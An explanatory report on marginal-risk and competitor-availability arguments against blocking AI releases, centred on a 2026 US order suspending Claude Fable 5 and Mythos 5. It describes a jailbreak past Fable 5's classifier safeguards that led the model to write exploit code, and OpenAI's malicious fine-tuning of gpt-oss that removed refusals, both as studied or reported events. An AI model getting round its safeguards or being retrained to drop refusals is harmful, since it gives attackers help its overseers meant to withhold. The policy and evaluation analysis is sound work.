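# Marginal-risk and competitor-availability arguments against blocking a single AI release

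## The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic, an American AI company, took its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government order. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* of 12 June 2026 that the capability behind the order was "widely available from other models". This is an example of the availability argument, the claim that blocking one model adds little safety because comparable models are, or soon will be, available from others. Security professionals made the same argument to the government in an open letter that weekend. The letter had over 40 signatories by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later reported more than 100.

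### What it means to block a model

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values it acquires in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model if they have to.

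An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a person with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyber attacks. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot offer such models as cheaper competitors to closed ones. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that a developer may train its model not to hack, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to do so.

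Fable 5 launched with several safeguards, which are measures that limit what users can get from a model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to study attacks. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

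A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one particular behaviour, while a universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. When the order arrived, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that somebody probably would eventually.

A government or the developer itself can block a release by refusing it outright, delaying it for testing, restricting access to chosen users, or recalling a model already in use. Anthropic described the June order as a recall. Two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the recall of that model became a restriction of access. A recall works only while the developer holds the only copies. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce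 the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A block on an open-weight model therefore has to come before its release.

None of the four forms stops a company from building its next model. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on computing power, which slow the growth of capability, from holding finished models back for longer tests, which does not.

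### The four premises

People who use the availability argument tend to state one or two of its steps and leave the rest to the listener. In full it runs like this:

1. Comparable capability is available elsewhere.
2. Those who would misuse the blocked model would switch to the substitute and do as much harm with it.
3. So the block removes little risk.
4. A block that removes little risk is not worth its cost.

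Conclusion: the block is futile.

Premise 1 is a claim about other models, and whether it is true depends on what "comparable" covers. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who led the open letter, told Axios that the White House appeared to be alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", which shows how an attacker could use a software flaw. The signatories wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do this too. But Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. Premise 1 can therefore be true of one behaviour of a model and false of the model as a whole.

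"Available" also needs a careful definition. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". A capability that exists only inside a rival's laboratory, or that few attackers could afford, would not meet that condition.

Premise 2 is the one that advocates most often leave unstated. It has two parts, that misusers would switch to a substitute and that the substitute would work as well for them. Supporters of open weights come close to stating the first part in a slogan that Astral Codex Ten quotes, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The second part is harder to establish. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, says in the WIRED article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that smaller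 and cheaper models can match the performance of Mythos and Fable "with more sophisticated prompting". If he is right, premise 2 depends on how many attackers know how to prompt the smaller models that way.

The substitution rate expresses both parts in one number. It is the share of would-be users of a blocked model who would get the same result from another one. Let *H* stand for the harm that misusers would do with the model if its developer released it, and *s* for the substitution rate among them. On the simplest assumptions, that each misuser would do equal harm and that those without an equivalent would do none, the block removes

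*H* × (1 − *s*).

The block removes none of the harm if *s* is 1 and a fifth of it if *s* is 0.8. These figures are invented, and in practice some people would switch to a poorer model and do part of the damage. But the formula shows that premise 2 has to establish that *s* is close to 1 among the people who would do the harm.

Premise 3 follows from the first two and concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. An evaluator could in principle measure this directly, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available. The framework also warns that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model could do later, because users can retrain it and weaken its protections.

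Premise 4 turns a finding about risk into advice about what to do. The argument needs it because a block that did no harm would be worth having even if it removed only one per cent of a serious risk. The argument therefore has to identify harms to weigh against that small benefit. The signatories of the open letter named several, writing that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, created uncertainty in the market and put American leadership in AI at risk. Anthropic objected that if a recall over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode and another signatory, combines premises 3 and 4 when he says the policy question is whether a given restriction "meaningfully reduces that risk" or mainly slows down the people who try to make systems safer.

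### Three versions

Under the single idea that blocking is pointless, speakers make three different claims, and each needs different premises.

**"It already exists."** Anthropic's statement and the open letter both take this form, which uses the four premises as stated above. A listener can check premise 1 immediately by giving the same task to the other models. Tarah Wheeler, chief security officer of the consulting firm TPO Group, told WIRED that other companies probably have capabilities like those of Mythos and are "holding them in reserve". Attackers cannot switch to an unreleased model, so her remark, if true, supports a claim about the near future, not the present.

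**"It will exist in months."** This version of premise 1 is a prediction. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED to expect such capabilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months". Schneier expects other models to match the creativity and tenacity of Mythos and Fable within months, and open-source models to do so slightly later. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, and Astral Codex Ten gives a similar figure for the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones.

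This interval is called the lag. Until it ends, misusers have nothing equivalent to switch to, so the block prevents whatever harm they would have done. This version of the argument therefore needs premises 1 and 2 in the future tense, plus a further premise that the harm a block prevents during the lag, and what defenders can do with the time, matter little. Not everyone who makes the forecast accepts this further premise. Graham offered his forecast as a reason to prepare now, and Astral Codex Ten, writing about the danger of an AI takeover, treats the six months as time for warning and planning.

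**"If we stop, a worse actor leads."** Stamos told Axios that it was "absolutely foolish" to shut down "our best capabilities" while, he said, the Chinese were using and stockpiling software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that democracies should slow AI development, but writes that if they slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes that passage at the start of a critique of "but China" arguments, Qian's name for arguments that cite China's progress in AI as a reason not to regulate it in the US.

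This last claim is about the harm that blocking would do. Suppose the blocked model has no equal anywhere and the block prevents a great deal of misuse. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are then all false. Someone who fears that China will take the lead in AI can accept all this and still oppose the block, because they think losing the lead would be worse than the misuse. They need to replace premise 4 with a stronger claim, that the harm from the block outweighs even a large reduction in risk. They also need to show that blocking the release would endanger the lead, since a developer barred from releasing a model can go on building.

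The worry about a worse actor requires premise 1 to be false for at least one capability. A country can lose a lead only if it has one, so anyone who says both that rivals already match a model and that blocking it would give them the lead must be referring to two different capabilities. Stamos's position can be read this way. He thought open-source Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws, but he attributed autonomous attack chains only to the Mythos models.

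### Two arguments that resemble it

A developer who opposes a block may also argue that the model is safe, or that its benefits outweigh its risks. Of the three arguments, only the availability argument depends on other companies' products, so it would fail if every other AI model disappeared. The safety argument would still hold if Fable 5's classifiers do stop misuse. The benefits argument would also be unaffected. Anthropic's launch announcement makes that argument with examples such as a change to a 50-million-line codebase that took the model a day and would have taken a team over two months.

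In practice the three appear together, and one sentence can combine two of them. In its June statement, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, which is evidence of safety. It then said that its approach made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". That claim relies on the safeguards but compares the model's risks with those of other companies' models. The comparison doesn't show how much total risk Fable 5 carries.

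The distinction matters most after a developer has admitted to a danger. Three days before the order, Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that models of the Mythos class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", meaning help in causing serious harm that those actors could not get from other sources, such as internet search engines. Anthropic did not withdraw this admission when it made the availability argument, and did not need to, because the admission was about what the models can do without safeguards and the argument was about what one reported jailbreak elicited. It also continued to say that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

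A regulator therefore cannot answer the availability argument with such a disclosure, because it covers only one model. Whether the block would achieve anything depends on other developers' models and the people who might switch to them, and the developer that made the disclosure may know little about either. Anthropic has since proposed making the comparison with other models routine. It is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, partly so that developers can report risk to governments consistently. The scale's first criterion is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, and a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same.

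### Where each premise meets its test

Measurements of how far rivals trail test premise 1, as does the question of whether they would have caught up without the release to learn from. The section on delay and unequal safeguards tests premise 2 and the claim that the lag is worth little. Premise 2 also assumes that harm comes from people who misuse a model, so a separate section covers risks that come from the model itself. The section on marginal risk and baselines examines what "little" means in premise 3. Premise 3 concerns one block at a time, and a later section considers what happens when every developer and government judges blocks this way. The law on "someone else will supply it" bears on the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. The history of the 2026 order applies all four premises to one case. Whether the argument has led regulators to hold back does not depend on whether its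 premises are true.

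## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

When someone says that blocking a model would remove little risk, they are subtracting one estimate from another. They estimate the risk in a world with the release and the risk in a world without it, and take the difference:

marginal risk = *R*(with the release) − *R*(baseline).

*R* is the expected harm over some period, and the baseline is the situation the evaluator chose for comparison. Absolute risk is the total, without subtracting the baseline risk. A dangerous model can have a marginal risk close to zero if the baseline is nearly as dangerous.

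In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in London, explain why marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. An evaluator who only wants to compare two models can give both the same tasks.

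### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Researchers who apply the term "marginal risk" to AI usually cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written while the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report on open weights. The paper examines the additional risk that open-weight models create relative to older technologies, closed models or other points of reference. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out AI takeover.

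They thought that researchers were talking past one another. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but anyone can find the same information on the internet, and a researcher who ignores the second fact will reach a different conclusion from one who starts with it. Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security, threat modelling, and divided it into six steps:

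1. **Identify the threat.** Name the kind of misuse, how somebody would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Criminals sent fraudulent emails and attacked power grids before open-weight models existed, and the analysis needs to establish how much of this already happens.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
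4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk. A spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Other uses of a model may be new or may overwhelm the defences.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.** Defenders adapt, and the models may help them, for instance by finding software flaws that need fixing.
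6. **State uncertainties and assumptions.** The result may depend on forecasts of how capable or cheap models will become, or how quickly attackers will learn to use them.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* that evaluators routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. The paper proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time, and fixing the description before testing begins, as medical researchers fix their analysis plans before a trial. The description affects estimates of marginal risk because a model may help a novice a great deal even if it adds nothing for a team of virologists.

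Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against their six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on fraudulent emails, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, offered no evidence at step 4. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, but did not say the studies were wrong. The studies also could not show that the risk was small, so the missing evidence does not support the availability argument. The seven studies date from 2019 to 2023 and concern much weaker models than those of 2026.

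When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves, they reached opposite results in two cases. In the first, the automated search for software flaws, they rated the marginal risk as low. Attackers already had tools for this, including free ones, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Defenders could also use the models to find and fix flaws. The researchers stated that their rating assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The autonomous attack chains that Alex Stamos attributed to the Mythos models in 2026 are a reason to recheck those assumptions.

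The second case was sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with simpler techniques. But a user can train an open model on pictures of a particular person and pass it on to people with no skill, who can run it on a phone or a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as considerable and saw no easy defence. Marginal risk can be large even when older tools exist, if the new one is much easier to use.

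They also note that their method covers only known risks and does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or against the downsides of withholding it. A finding of low marginal risk can therefore support premise 3 of the availability argument, but premise 4, that the benefits of the block do not justify its downsides, needs a separate case.

### One model against four baselines

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a harmful task that requires expert knowledge, and 105 of them succeed using a new open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The number of successes the release added depends on what these people would have used without it.

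| Baseline | Successes without the new model | Successes with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet, only books and the person's own training | 10 | 105 | 95 |
| Web search | 40 | 105 | 65 |
| Existing closed models with safeguards | 60 | 105 | 45 |
| Existing open-weight models, safeguards removed | 100 | 105 | 5 |

Absolute risk is the same in every row. But with correct arithmetic, a critic can use the first row to say that the model makes success ten times as likely, and the developer can use the last row to say that it adds 5%.

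Anthropic used two of these baselines within a few days in June 2026. In its admission about Mythos-class models, it compared them with sources such as search engines (the second row). In its objection to the recall, it made the comparison with other AI models (the third or fourth row). The two statements would not have contradicted each other even if they had concerned the same capability.

The third row is the hardest to fill in because it depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. If attackers can easily jailbreak it, the 60 rises towards 100 and the open release adds less risk.

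The fourth row assumes that all 1,000 people know about the existing open-weight models and can run them. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because malicious users may not realise which model would help them most, and moving from a closed model to an open one can take effort. Suppose that half of the 1,000 have never heard of the older open models and would use web search instead, but would all hear about the new one. The baseline is then 70 successes, and the release adds 35, seven times as many as the table shows.

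The right baseline for a regulator who wants to know what a block would achieve is whatever misusers would use instead. If that is an existing open-weight model, the developer's 5% is the relevant figure. The regulator can't tell from that figure whether 105 successes a year is tolerable, and the first two rows are more informative for that question.

Developers often don't say which baseline they use to measure marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Several policies also refer to competitors' models, so a company's baseline can depend on what its rivals have released.

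### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to choose its baselines in 2025 as it prepared to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this measure flawed because a determined attacker can retrain the weights. They took the attacker's role and trained the finished gpt-oss model further to find out how dangerous they could make it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Their hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

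The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour the trainer wants, to train the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero without any loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had deliberately introduced errors. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles used in competitions.

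In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that does not refuse, as a high estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version. In cybersecurity, their only baseline was the public version of o3, which hardly ever refused.

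The comparison with o3 also served as an absolute test, because OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
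|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology (multiple choice) | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
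| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | Similar |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | No comparison | Worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | No comparison | Both scored zero |

Retraining made a large difference in biology. On the long-answer test, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the researchers' 20% estimate for human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model already complied with every request and failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

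Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier, and that its marginal risk was small. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers list many limitations. Their training data were fairly small and contained no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Their agents had only simple tools, and an attacker with better ones might get more out of the model. Some harmful abilities depend on knowledge that OpenAI filtered out of the training data, and an attacker might put it back. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real task, and some results had margins of error of several points. The researchers also considered only test scores, though one model may be easier to run or retrain than another.

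These limitations bias the result in different directions. The first three mean that gpt-oss could be more dangerous than the tests showed. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, so those models also scored below what an attacker could achieve with them, which makes the gap between them and gpt-oss look larger than it is. This strengthens the finding of a small margin over open-weight models. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about marginal risk, because it assumes that o3's safeguards would not stop an attacker. If they would stop most attackers, an open-weight model of about the same ability adds more risk than the scores suggest.

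The result also looks different against a human baseline. Zhang points out that the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts on the biology test of know-how and troubleshooting. So gpt-oss added little to a group of models that was already close to expert level on that test.

In an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, call OpenAI's approach sensible on its face but "based on a moving target". They object that it relied on the company's own framework, without outside oversight, although SecureBio took part in the testing. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for later releases.

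### Baseline drift

The problem with a moving baseline is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that developers release ten models one after another, each 5% more dangerous than the last, and that each developer compares its model only with the one before. Every evaluation reports a marginal risk of 5%. But the increases multiply:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

In the invented example above, the existing open-weight models let 100 people in 1,000 succeed, and the first new release raised this to 105. If each later release also raised the number by 5%, the tenth would bring it to about 163, making that model about 63% more dangerous than the one before the series. After fifteen releases, the number would have more than doubled.

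Each of the ten evaluations correctly reports the difference between two neighbouring models, but nobody is responsible for reporting the sum of these differences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even if each looks acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this "risk creep".

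Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method. They wrote that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to the High level, or the more serious Critical level, even if each one added little risk. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

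Developers can also reduce the marginal risk of each release without reducing the overall danger, by making smaller releases more often. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives an example in which twenty releases that each add about 2.5% end up in the same place as ten that each add 5%, though each smaller release looks half as risky. A rule that allowed any release below 3% would block all ten of the larger releases but none of the smaller ones.

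Drift can affect assessments of jailbreaks as well as whole models. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, the same jailbreak would score lower each year as weaker models caught up, even though an attacker could still do just as much with it.

The 63% figure assumes that defences do not change. If hospitals, banks and software companies improve their defences as fast as the models improve, total harm need not rise. Evaluators are supposed to consider this in step 5 of the six-step framework. But they also need evidence that defences are improving, and comparing the scores of two successive models will not provide it.

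### An absolute ceiling

The obvious remedy is a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator bars any model that would let more than 120 of the 1,000 people succeed. The first three releases in the series reach about 105, 110 and 116 and pass. The fourth would reach 122, so the regulator blocks it, even though that is only 5% more than the third.

A fixed limit on absolute risk prevents drift only if someone can measure that risk, and evaluators turned to comparisons because absolute risk is hard to measure. In practice, developers limit capability instead and treat it as a sign of risk. Even these limits can depend on a baseline. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology refers to help beyond what novices could otherwise get, which someone still has to determine. If that baseline includes the latest open-weight models, the limit shifts as those models improve.

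A ceiling on each model also doesn't limit their combined risk. Ten models just under the limit may do more harm than one, especially if they make different mistakes or reach different users. And a ceiling that binds only some developers has little effect once another developer exceeds it. If a foreign company publishes an open-weight model at 125, nobody can recall it, and blocking a domestic model at 122 may achieve very little. The availability argument then applies again, even though everybody agrees the risk is too high, because the ceiling didn't cover the foreign company.

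The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says a fixed standard could put careful developers at a competitive disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It regards the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline as an open question, and suggests that companies might benefit from a common approach.

So far developers have set most release limits themselves. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want AI safety institutes, subject experts and international oversight bodies to define the thresholds, and governments to enforce them. Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate safety before release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This would take the decision away from the companies that profit from a release. It would also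 require institutes and governments in different countries to agree on a threshold, which they have not done.

Williams and colleagues describe a principle from European transport regulation, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is a marginal test with a permitted increase of zero, so a series of approvals cannot add up to 63%. The standard rises as new systems become safer. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, but it would prohibit any model that gives attackers more help than the best existing one, unless better safeguards made up for the difference. That would rule out most open-weight releases that advance the frontier.

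### The case for keeping the marginal test

An absolute limit used alone can lead a regulator to restrict a tool that is no worse than those everyone already uses. Suppose a new model explains how a dangerous virus spreads. If officials ask only whether the information is dangerous, they will block the model. If they ask what the model adds, they may find the same explanation in a textbook or through a search engine, and by their original reasoning they would have to block those too. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. That result applies to the models of the time, but an evaluator who used no baseline would have missed it.

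Blocking an open model that adds no risk deprives people of its benefits without making anyone safer. Researchers need model weights for some kinds of safety work, companies and hospitals use open models to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small developers build on them because they cannot afford to train their own.

The marginal test can also show where an intervention would help. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case it may be better to intervene at later stages, such as obtaining the materials. The test does not always favour release, as their own finding on intimate images shows. Its advocates therefore have a strong case for requiring a marginal estimate before any block, but a weaker one for treating a low estimate as sufficient for release, because ten releases with low estimates could together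 increase risk substantially.

### Using both tests

Some developers now use the two tests for different decisions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, uses the marginal comparison to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. A release that exceeds the best closed models should receive the most intensive testing, with an outside audit. One that matches them gets standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only a simplified check.

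An absolute test then decides whether the release can go ahead. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, but should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a fixed threshold in a field such as cyber attacks or biological threats, and the developer should then suspend the release. The thresholds should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer gives up control when it publishes the weights. To deal with drift, developers should periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

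The ceiling in this scheme is partly flexible. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend judging a model's danger against society's ability to withstand it, including cyber defences and controls on DNA synthesis. A capability that is unacceptable one year may therefore become acceptable later. This is reasonable if the defences have improved, but it gives a developer that wants to publish a reason to overrate them.

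Z.AI staged the release of its model GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI, which wanted to release the model, also decided when the evidence was good enough to do so.

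## The 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that its safeguards made Fable 5 fit for public release. The US government overruled the company three days after the launch. Anthropic made the availability argument to officials on the day of the order and later ran an experiment to support it.

### From launch to shutdown

In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. By early June about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cyber defence, according to Wingrove and Metz in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few of these partners and Fable 5 to everyone. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for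 government testing before release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

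On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its cloud computing, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified a number of software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

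Accounts of Amazon's role differ. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings personally to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models, not specifically about Anthropic.

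On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a Commerce Department licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees.

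Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In that account, Amodei said the company could not keep the model available under these terms, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the account is right, Lutnick intended a recall, although his letter formally concerned only foreigners.

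According to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter beyond citing laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use. Reuters, which also saw the letter, treated that concern as the reason for the restrictions, reporting that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak separately and only orally.

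Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July. Some websites reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June, but Anthropic's posts contradict them, and four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that same day about the model's "continued unavailability".

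### The administration's case

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. He presented the post as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government. He wrote that Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's cyber capabilities get them. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." He wrote that the administration had then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

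Anonymous officials focused on Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Another used the word "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had not refused to fix anything, and that officials had asked for the model's removal without explaining the problem. In both accounts, Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials asked. Even thezvi, who calls the jailbreak claim baseless, thinks Anthropic should have complied and argued afterwards.

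These officials had two answers to the claim that other models could do the same. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability in the guardrails, "big or small", because the company itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon. On this view, it doesn't matter whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws. *American Government Takes Down Claude* (thezvi) replies that no developer can make a usable model without any such vulnerability, so a duty to prevent all of them would rule out every model. To avoid that result, the duty would have to depend on how severe a jailbreak is.

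The other answer came from an official who told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This official accepted the comparison with competitors but compared whole models, whereas Anthropic compared what one jailbreak had produced.

*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, gives a version of the government's case that does not depend on how Anthropic behaved. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily defeat those safeguards, the released model carries the risk that led Anthropic to withhold the version without them. The argument is valid, but it depends on the safeguards being easy to defeat, which the Amazon report would have to show.

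### The case against the order

Anthropic argued in its statement of 12 June that the technique had exposed a small number of previously known, minor flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories also noted that AI had been writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. OpenAI's Daybreak offers similar tools for finding and repairing flaws, and the government had not restricted it.

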